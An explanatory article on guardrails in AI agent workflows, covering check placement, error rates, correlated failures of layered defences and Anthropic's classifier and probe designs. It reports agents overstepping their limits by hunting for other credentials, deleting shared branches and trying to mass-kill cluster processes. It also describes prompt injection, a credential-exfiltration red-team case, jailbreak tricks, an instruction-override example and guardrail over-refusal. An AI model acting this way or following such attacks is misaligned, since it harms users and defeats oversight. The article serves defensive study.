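# Guardrails in multi-step AI agent workflows: where to place checks, and what they do for misuse and user trust

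## What an agent workflow is and what a guardrail does

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it has finished its task. Businesses use agents to write software, handle complaints, search documents and make payments. Guardrails are automatic checks on the requests an agent receives, the material it reads, the actions it proposes and the answers it sends back. A check can let an item through, stop it, change it or pass it to a person. Developers install guardrails partly to make deliberate misuse harder, and partly so that ordinary users can leave an agent to work without watching every step. A check that does one of these jobs well may do little for the other.

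### The agent loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) defines a workflow as the sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, such as resolving a customer service issue or booking a table. A system is an agent if its language model decides which step comes next, so simple chatbots and programs that sort messages by sentiment are not agents.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, works. When the user sends a request, the harness (the ordinary software around the model) combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far, then sends all of this text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run something, such as a command, a search or a payment. The harness runs any tool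 call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this cycle until the model returns a message without a tool call. Most planning happens within the model's step, though Codex also gives the model a tool for writing down and updating its plan.

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, gives a small example. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model first runs the tests, which report three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. The job takes three rounds of tool calls and a final message telling the user that the tests pass. Bigger jobs chain dozens of calls, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds before it answers.

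The model only produces text. The harness acts on that text, for example by changing a file or accessing a bank account, so a check can always run before the action. The loop is also inherently vulnerable because tool results go into the same prompt as the user's request, so a web page or an email can influence what the model does next.

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers can put a data source behind an MCP "server", and any AI application that supports the protocol can connect to it without custom code for each pairing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. However, tools connected through MCP can fall outside an agent's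 own safeguards. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and networks the tool can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which Bolin says must enforce their own guardrails.

An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. OpenAI distinguishes between a "manager" pattern, in which one agent keeps control and calls specialist agents as tools, and a handoff, in which control and the conversation pass entirely to the next agent. Delegation makes it harder to tell who requested a task. A sub-agent receives the delegating agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a task that no human requested can look fully authorised.

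### A shop's support agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers complaints. A customer writes that a teapot arrived broken, asks for a refund and attaches an email that seems to come from the courier. The agent looks up the order record and finds a $40 teapot in a $180 order. It reads the email, then gets an answer to a question about the delivery from a sub-agent that can search the courier's tracking pages. The agent proposes a $40 refund, the harness pays it, and the agent writes a reply to the customer.

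There are at least six places in that short run where a check could stand.

| Point in the run | What a check there would receive | What might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint | The customer's message, before the model reads it | A false claim, or an order to ignore the shop's rules |
| Order record and email | Material on its way into the prompt | Instructions planted in the email |
| Delegation | The task as the agent words it for the sub-agent | Work the customer never asked for |
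| The sub-agent's return | Its findings, perhaps with a log of its steps | Findings that a hostile web page has shaped |
| The refund call | Amount, order and account, before payment | Too much money, or the wrong recipient |
| The reply | The text, before the customer gets it | Another customer's address, or a promise the shop won't keep |

Commercial products divide the run in similar ways. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, supports four "intervention points": user input, tool call, tool response and output. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight, adding the start and end of a session and the moments just before and after each query to the model.

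### Four sources of harm

A bad refund can result from misuse or from prompt injection. In misuse, the customer fraudulently claims that an intact teapot is damaged, or tells the agent to forget its instructions and pay out $1,000, which is close to the example attack in OpenAI's guide. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, the courier's email might contain a line directing refunds to a different account, and the customer who forwarded it might not know.

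The other two can happen without a bad actor. An overeager action is a step that goes beyond what the user authorised in order to achieve the user's goal. For example, the agent refunds all $180 when the customer complained about only one teapot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes real cases from an internal incident log for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Another, asked to "clean up old branches", issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong. It thinks a resource is for testing when other people depend on it, or, in the shop's case, it refunds the wrong one of two similar orders.

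Anthropic's list also includes a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, though the company said in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. Anthropic argues that the defence is the same for all these causes, since blocking the action works whatever produced it. That holds only if the check can recognise the action as bad, and the evidence it needs is in a different place for each cause. An injection can be found in the email, and an overeager refund can be found by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent proposed. A competent fraud may leave no evidence in the conversation.

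The categories overlap in some cases. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) groups malicious and careless users together, although someone who runs a destructive command without understanding it hardly intends harm. The same article describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine-looking setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. The attacker was a third party, but the instruction arrived as the user's own request, so a check that compares actions with what the user asked for would find no mismatch.

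### Guardrails, safety training and sandboxes

A guardrail is an automatic check outside the agent's own reasoning that can allow, block, alter or escalate what passes through it. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as a filter that looks for card numbers. Others are classifiers, models that sort text or actions into classes such as allowed and disallowed. Anthropic describes the classifiers that guard its Fable models against biological misuse as smaller, automated AI systems. Sources use the term "guardrail" differently. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) uses it only for checks on a model's input and output, and lists the gateways and access controls that allow or block tool calls under other headings. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses it more broadly, for automatic checks on input, output or tool behaviour, and contrasts these with review, where the run pauses for a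 decision on a sensitive action.

Safety training changes the model itself. A well-trained model may refuse to pay a fraudulent claim even without an outside check, but an email persuasive enough to redirect the agent has already got past the agent's own caution. A separate check can use different information and won't necessarily fail when the agent does.

A sandbox restricts the agent's environment. If the support agent's network connection reaches only the order database and the payment service, the agent cannot mail customer files elsewhere, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's main distinction is between limits on the environment, which restrict what an agent can do at all, and measures such as training and classifiers, which shape what it tends to do and sometimes fail. For judging how far to rely on a classifier, this grouping is more useful than separating training from guardrails.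 That separation still matters because a shop that buys access to another company's model can add a check but usually can't retrain the model.

### What a check can do on a hit

A guardrail's most drastic response is to end the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that in the company's software kit for agents, a check on the user's input or the final output does this by raising an error. A check on a single tool call can instead refuse that call, return a message in place of the result and let the agent carry on. If a refund is refused because it exceeds the price of the teapot, for example, the message can give that reason and the agent can then propose $40. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or refuses actions in the user's place, also lets the agent carry on after a refusal, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals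 in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

Some checks change the content that passes through them and let the run continue. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for another developer's toolkit, lists redaction as a possible response, which could, for example, keep a card number in the order record from reaching the model. Auto mode also has a check on incoming material that leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning that the agent should treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. This is a weak remedy on its own because it works only if the agent follows the warning.

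A flagged request can also go to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works for the Fable series, up to Fable 5.2. By default, Anthropic's apps rerun flagged biology requests on Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests for offensive hacking techniques on Opus 4.8, and they notify the user. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked without being rerun on another model. These checks also cover files, search results and content from connected services, so a user can trigger one with text somebody else wrote.

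Finally, a check can refer a case to a person. OpenAI recommends this when an agent keeps failing and before sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds.

How much work a false alarm wastes depends on how the guardrail responds. A mistaken refusal wastes one step if the agent can recover from it, but a mistaken halt after forty steps may waste the whole job. Designers can therefore make a check more sensitive when its response is mild.

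### Counting the errors

A check can allow an action it should stop or stop one it should allow, and the rates of these two errors have different denominators. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, and the shop should refuse 20 of them. If a check stops 17 of those 20 and lets three through, its miss rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. If it also stops 49 of the 980 proper refunds, its false-block rate is 5%. Anthropic and most technical writing call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.

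Staff at the shop would have 66 stopped refunds to review, and 49 of them, about three in four, would be fine. This happens even when the check is working properly, because bad refunds are so rare that a small error rate on the good ones produces more alarms than the bad ones do. A stricter check would catch some of the three bad refunds that were missed but stop more than 49 good ones, and a looser check would do the reverse.

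False blocks and misses both become more likely as a workflow gets longer. If a check wrongly stops 5% of acceptable actions, and its errors are independent, a run of 40 acceptable actions has an 87% chance of at least one false block. At 0.5%, the chance is still 18%. An agent that gets three tries at a forbidden action, against a check with a 15% miss rate, would succeed 39% of the time if the tries were independent. Real tries seldom are, because a check that has caught one version of a command will often catch the next, but this cumulative risk is why auto mode limits the number of refusals. Both error rates cover only the items that reach the check, so neither would include a refund issued by another route.

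### From chatbots to agents

Early guardrail tools checked conversations. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) presented a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA that sits between the user and the model and enforces rules written by the developer. They called these rules programmable rails, in contrast to the rails that training embeds in a model. In their test, checking both input and output raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 93% to nearly 99%, while blocking 2% of helpful ones, but they still advised against relying on the toolkit alone. Two months later, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a classifier from Meta, a small language model trained to label text safe or unsafe under six categories of harm. It treats checking the user's prompt and checking the model's response as separate tasks, a distinction the researchers found in none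 of the moderation services then available. By 2025, when OpenAI published its guide, guardrails also covered actions. The guide lists a relevance classifier for off-topic requests, a safety classifier for attempts to subvert the agent, a filter for personal data, moderation for hateful or violent content, plain rules such as blocklists and length limits, and a check that answers suit the company's brand. For agents, it adds a rating of low, medium or high risk for every tool, based on whether the tool can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. OpenAI advised layering these guardrails because a single one is unlikely to protect enough, but gave no measurements of how much each further layer adds.

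## Why several checks can be safer than one, and when they are not

OpenAI and many others advise layering guardrails. The argument is that a separate check will catch some of the harmful actions an agent's model sometimes chooses, because the check and the model make mistakes on different cases. If the check runs between the model and the outside world, it catches those actions before they do damage, so adding checks should reduce harm.

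Safety engineers call the use of several layers of checks defence in depth. It is also commonly called the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests this approach for general-purpose AI but says it is unlikely to be sufficient on its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", though a few researchers have begun to measure it.

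Models make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that, in a long session, tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The permission checker flagged the commands before they ran.

Checks don't always act that early. By default, OpenAI's software kit runs guardrails at the same time as the agent, so an agent could issue a refund while a check on the customer's message is still running. Other monitors read the record of a session only after it ends. They can help a company reverse a payment or close an account, but they can't prevent anything during the session. That may be good enough when someone can undo the harm. But when a payment is going to a stranger's account, the harness has to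 wait for the check to finish before letting the payment through.

### Whether two checks fail on the same cases

The most doubtful premise is that the checks miss different cases. Suppose the shop's refunds pass through a rule filter and then an AI judge, and each would miss 20% of bad refunds on its own (a rate assumed for easy arithmetic). If their errors are independent, the judge misses 20% of what the filter missed, so the pair misses 4% of bad refunds. But if the judge misses 70% of what the filter missed, because the same kinds of refunds get past both, the pair misses 14%.

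The more checks there are, the more it matters whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. That rises to 10% of cases if the failures coincide perfectly, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

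Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks that see the same input. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two checks that each miss 20%, the formula gives 4% plus 16% times ρ, so the 14% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Correlation reduces the benefit of adding another check, but some benefit remains as long as that check blocks anything the existing one lets through.

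Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how correlated the errors of different checks on agent actions were. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, whereas independent errors would have given 1.1%. The text patterns alone missed more, 13.4%, but the patterns and one judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what independent errors would give.

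Yang also calculated how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate as each combination. Any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the patterns plus a judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies barely helped. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same point about software pipelines in which similar models write, defend and test the code. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

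A check's own accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it adds to a set of checks. When Yang gave the text patterns an extra set of rules for cloud services, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but the combined system did no better because the judges were already catching every dangerous action that the new rules caught.

These results don't mean a list of patterns is enough. The patterns missed 53% of the cloud-administration actions that the standard rules did not cover. Even a fully independent check with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other check misses. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the patterns and judges overlapped considerably more. Yang detected no correlation between patterns and judges in the main test set but could not rule one out.

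A human reviewer is about as different from a classifier as a check can be, but the two can still miss the same commands. In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. The permission checker missed 116 of these commands, and the testers caught six of those, so combining the two checks would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. Testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the checker's. The overlap in errors reduced the benefit of combining the checks, but the main problem was that the testers caught so few commands overall.

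Researchers disagree about why checks overlap. Some cases may be hard for every judge, in which case replacing one judge with another will not help much. Yang estimates that shared difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method. Giving the checks different evidence is more promising in principle. All of Yang's layers read the same action text, so the study does not show how much checks at different points in a workflow overlap. In Claude Code's auto mode, one check reads incoming material and another judges actions without seeing that material. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one, though its account of the design does not report how often both miss.

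### When someone is looking for the gap

This arithmetic assumes that dangerous actions arrive at random. That is reasonable for honest mistakes and overeager actions, since an agent that misreads an order record isn't trying to find a case that both checks miss. But a user intent on misuse may be looking for such a case, and so may a third party who plants instructions in an email. Yang's study included neither kind of adversary.

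Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model they chose because its weak safety training would let the safeguards fail often enough to study. They ran automated attacks that adapted to each defence. Under the main attack, a classifier that reads prompts and responses cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. One other safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time. The system therefore depended mostly on one safeguard, whose effectiveness varied with the attack.

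The researchers also combined the miss rates of individual safeguards to estimate how often attacks would beat the whole stack. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that developers test safeguards both singly and together. Testing them singly locates a weak component, and testing them together can expose problems that appear only when components interact.

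### Either may block, or both must agree

In the workflows described so far, any one check can block an action. Designers can instead block an action only when two checks agree, and this choice matters as much as the quality of the checks. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls the first arrangement "screening" and the second "confirmation".

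In the table below, each check has an assumed miss rate of 20% and an assumed false-block rate of 5%. In the overlapping columns, the judge misses 70% of what the filter missed and wrongly flags half of what the filter wrongly flagged.

| Arrangement | Misses, independent | Misses, overlapping | False blocks, independent | False blocks, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
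| Either may block | 4% | 14% | 9.75% | 7.5% |
| Both must agree | 36% | 26% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Screening reduces misses and increases false blocks, and confirmation does the opposite. The more the checks make the same mistakes, the closer either arrangement comes to performing like a single check. In the extreme case, according to *Agentic Security* (2026), a confirming model that repeats the original model's mistakes adds nothing. The paper recommends a confirming check that is meaningfully different, such as one that uses a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a rule about something the original model cannot fake. Yang's results suggest that changing the provider is the weakest of these options.

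Confirmation also takes less computation than screening, because the second check examines only what the first one flagged, usually a small share of the traffic, rather than everything it passed. Claude Code's permission checker uses confirmation. Adding the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in return for an agent that rarely stops without good reason.

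Using many safeguards together can make a system unusable. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from their separate refusal rates. The researchers had set the adjustable safeguards to block only 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, but that rate did not hold for other harmless prompts. Overlapping false alarms would normally make the total lower than predicted, so the safeguards probably interfered with each other. Some of them alter the prompt that the next one receives.

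A vote among many judges may do little to avoid this trade-off, because the judges can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 100 human answers per item for comparison. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the two others, the best judge beat the panel. Judging sentences differs from judging refunds, but the finding is close enough to Yang's that a shop should be wary of paying for nine judges.

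### Long runs and rare dangers

Even a low false-block rate adds up over a long run. Claude Code's checker wrongly blocks only 0.4% of acceptable calls, but if errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 acceptable calls is about 55% (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). The checker also misses 17% of dangerous attempts, so under the same assumption, the chance that at least one of five gets through is about 61% (1 − 0.83⁵).

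Errors probably cluster in real sessions. A project with an unusual server may trigger the same false alarm all day while other projects trigger none, so fewer sessions would be affected than the calculation implies. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a denial, justified or not. Misses are more serious here than false alarms because a single miss can let an agent delete a database.

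Most of the shop's stopped refunds were false alarms because bad refunds were rare. Even with a much lower false-block rate, most alarms can still be false if dangerous actions are even rarer. If 10 of 10,000 checked actions are dangerous, a check with Claude Code's error rates stops about 8 of them, along with 40 of the 9,990 safe ones. Only one alarm in six is real, and anyone reviewing the alarms may start to dismiss them.

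Published tests tend to hide this because they contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations. They also calculated that if only 2% of sessions were hijacked, one of their detectors would raise 12 false alerts for every true one, even though it ranks a hijacked session above a clean one 88% of the time.

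The same researchers tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Running on an open Llama model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of clean ones in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. At a 2% attack rate, about one alert in ten would be true. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of clean ones, so about one alert in three would be true at the same attack rate. When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of true alerts far more than catching a few more attacks does.

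Adding a pattern-based check to an AI judge can help if the two make different mistakes, but the pattern-based check may still raise too many false alarms to be allowed to block actions. In *StepShield* (2026), one such check caught 86% of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of acceptable behaviour. Because only 8% of the test cases were rogue, just 9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 60% for a language-model judge.

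A second check that reviews only the alarms can remove most of the false ones. If a check with the assumed 20% miss rate and 5% false-block rate reviewed the 48 alarms from the earlier example, and its errors were independent, it would keep 6 or 7 of the 8 true alarms and only 2 of the 40 false ones. Another remedy is to check fewer things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the share of real attacks among the items checked. The shop could send only refunds above $100 to its AI judge. If fraud is more common among large claims, a larger share of its alarms would be real, but small frauds would go through unexamined.

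### False security, delay and lost work

Having several checks can make people careless. A shop with five checks that each miss 20% of bad refunds might multiply the rates, conclude that only about 3 in 10,000 bad refunds will get through, and raise the agent's spending limit. If the checks tend to miss the same bad refunds, the shop could lose more than it did with one check and a low limit. It is safer to measure how much all the checks together miss before relaxing any other safeguard, but that measurement is easy to get wrong.

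A count of blocked items reveals little, because error rates can only be measured on examples whose correct labels are known (*Persona Guardrail*, 2026). A guardrail can also get credit for attacks the model would have refused anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals and compares both with an undefended model. For one model, a text guardrail cut the success rate of text attacks from 45% to 0%, but that of image attacks only from 60% to 59%.

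A check can also perform worse on a different kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that a later version of Meta's Llama Guard classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with false-block rates of about 10% in both cases. A team worried about prompt injection would learn little from the 85% figure.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend on what counts as a catch. One of Yang's judges often referred dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches, which made it the most accurate in the group, but 9.8% if they count as misses, which is close to the other judges' rates. The lower figure is meaningful only for a company that has someone reading the referrals.

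Delay is the easier drawback to reduce. *Persona Guardrail* kept at least 90% of its checks under 100 milliseconds at every load tested, and 200 checks at 100 milliseconds each would add about 20 seconds to a run. Slower designs can make an application unusable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that act through a physical or simulated body, and the slowest made the agent take about 20 times as long on safe tasks.

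False blocks reduced those agents' usefulness more than delay did. The agent completed 62% of safe tasks without a guardrail and 59% with Llama Guard checking at the perception stage, where false alarms were below 3%. It completed 45% with a guardrail that wrongly flagged 27% of safe cases at the planning stage. Giving that guardrail a camera image reduced its false alarms and raised completion to 51%, but it also missed more attacks.

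Dung and Mai call such drawbacks a "safety tax" and warn that the higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to skip the protection. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how often something dangerous comes up. *AgentGuard* (2026) added a guardrail to Claude Code and tested it on 100 tasks that mixed ordinary work with adversarial steps. Correct handling of those steps rose from 25% to 63%. Completion of the harmless work fell from 49% to 42%, a difference small enough to be chance, though the guarded agent also refused too much in 19% of runs. The share of tasks in which the agent both completed the harmless work and handled the adversarial steps correctly rose from 22% to 35%. In everyday use, where most tasks contain no adversarial step, the guardrail would help much less and could still make the agent refuse legitimate work.

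## Checks on the user's request and on the final answer

The two oldest guardrails check the user's message and the agent's final answer. They are also the easiest to install, because every application has a message and an answer. In the shop's refund run, they check the complaint and the reply, but not the courier's email or the refund. They work best against misuse, because someone who wants instructions for something harmful normally has to ask for them and then receive them. They are weaker when an action causes the harm, since a payment may not appear in either text.

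### What each check receives and returns

An input check is simple to build. In OpenAI's software kit, the developer writes a function that receives the same input as the agent. The function can apply a fixed rule or query a small model. It returns details of what it found and a yes-or-no value called a tripwire. A yes stops the run, and the developer's own code controls what the customer is told. An output check works the same way on the agent's final output.

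The kit runs an input check only if it is attached to the first agent in the workflow, and an output check only if it is attached to the last. If the shop's complaints agent hands the conversation to a refunds agent, an input check attached to the refunds agent won't run, even though that agent has access to the money.

An input check can stop a bad request before the agent acts, but the wording of a request often reveals little about what the agent will do. For example, "Please refund my broken teapot" is an acceptable request whether the right refund is $40, $180 or nothing. An output check can catch another customer's address in a reply, whether it got there through misuse, prompt injection or a mistake, but it runs only after the agent has finished its work.

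### Waiting for the check or running alongside it

A developer can make the agent wait for the input check or start both at once. Suppose the check takes half a second and the model takes three seconds to choose its first action. Waiting adds half a second to every run. Starting both at once avoids that delay, and the check still finishes before the agent acts. If the check takes five seconds, though, an agent running in parallel may already have used a tool by the time the check flags the request.

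OpenAI runs the check and the agent in parallel by default but recommends the blocking mode to developers who care more about safety and cost than about speed. With a blocking check, developers don't pay to run the agent's model on rejected requests, and the savings add up if that model is expensive and the check is cheap.

The right choice depends on what the agent does first. If it starts by reading the order record, a late verdict does little damage because the harness can discard the work. If its first step might be to issue a refund, the agent should wait for the verdict. A harness could also let the agent read immediately but hold back any action that changes something until the verdict arrives. This would keep most of the time saving, but it relies on the developer having correctly marked which tools change things.

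An output check can't run alongside the whole job, because there is no final answer until the end. It must either delay the answer or check it while the model is still writing it.

### Checking an answer while it streams

Most chat applications stream their answers, displaying each token (a word or part of a word) as the model generates it. Checking the full answer before displaying it would leave the user looking at an empty screen. A streaming classifier instead rescores the whole answer so far after each token and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

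When a check cuts off an answer partway, the user keeps the text that has already appeared. That is tolerable when the harm lies in long, detailed instructions, because the first few lines are of little use. It is a poor way to protect a card number, which is only a few tokens long and may appear in full before the cut. For short secrets, the application has to hold the text back until a check has cleared it.

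Developers also have to handle streams that a classifier cuts off. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, part of Anthropic's API documentation, such a stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", a category and an explanation. Input that fails validation produces an error code, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says a classifier refusal is technically a normal response, not an error. A harness that checks only for errors could therefore treat an incomplete step as finished. Anthropic advises developers to watch for the stop reason, clear the conversation's context automatically and retry on another model.

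### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of its own input and output checks, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It built them to stop jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to produce material that its safeguards should prevent. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many harmful questions. The published tests focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these classifiers address misuse and would not prevent errors such as a mistaken refund.

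The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The researchers generate artificial examples from these rules and train the classifier on them. If the policy changes, they can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

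*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which had one classifier for the input and another for the streamed output. The input classifier also looked for attempts to get around the output classifier. Anthropic reports that the pair cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of harmless queries refused by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

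#### Judging the answer together with the request

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attacks split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. The output classifier then received text that looked harmless, and only the request showed what the words stood for.

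Such tricks also tend to make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut the model's score from 74% to as little as 32%. Others lowered the score less, so attackers may find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation. It more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, and it also refused fewer production queries, probably because it had better evidence. In the shop, too, a reply such as "Done, I've sent it to the address you gave me" is impossible to judge without the customer's message. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the two classifiers it replaced.

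#### The two-stage design

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the large one, which made the decision. A false alarm at the first stage used some extra computation but did not interrupt the user, so the researchers could make that stage very sensitive. This arrangement is confirmation, which Claude Code's permission checker also uses.

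The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a threefold reduction, and everything else, including the two-stage arrangement, accounted for a factor of about 1.8. The first stage still had to process all the traffic and used about 77% of the remaining compute, so the obvious next step was to make it much more efficient.

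#### What a linear probe adds

As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the activations at token t, W and b are the learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

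Training the probe is harder than running it, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but a streaming check needs a score at every token. Suppose two answers begin identically and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not end an answer. They then gave more weight in training to the tokens where this average, z̄, was high:

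wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. This rule gives little weight to the harmless opening of a harmful answer, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. The heavy penalty is appropriate because, in use, a single flag cuts off everything that follows.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. With access to all the model's layers, the probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. This was nearly as good as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, though the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

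Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Yang's text patterns complemented an AI judge in much the same way. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. But a probe needs access to that activity, so the shop could not add one to a model it uses through another company's service.

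#### How much the successive versions improved

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and about 5.5% go on to the separate classifier. For those, the system adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's and bases its decision on the total.

The table gives the results for all four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would provide.

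| Version | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

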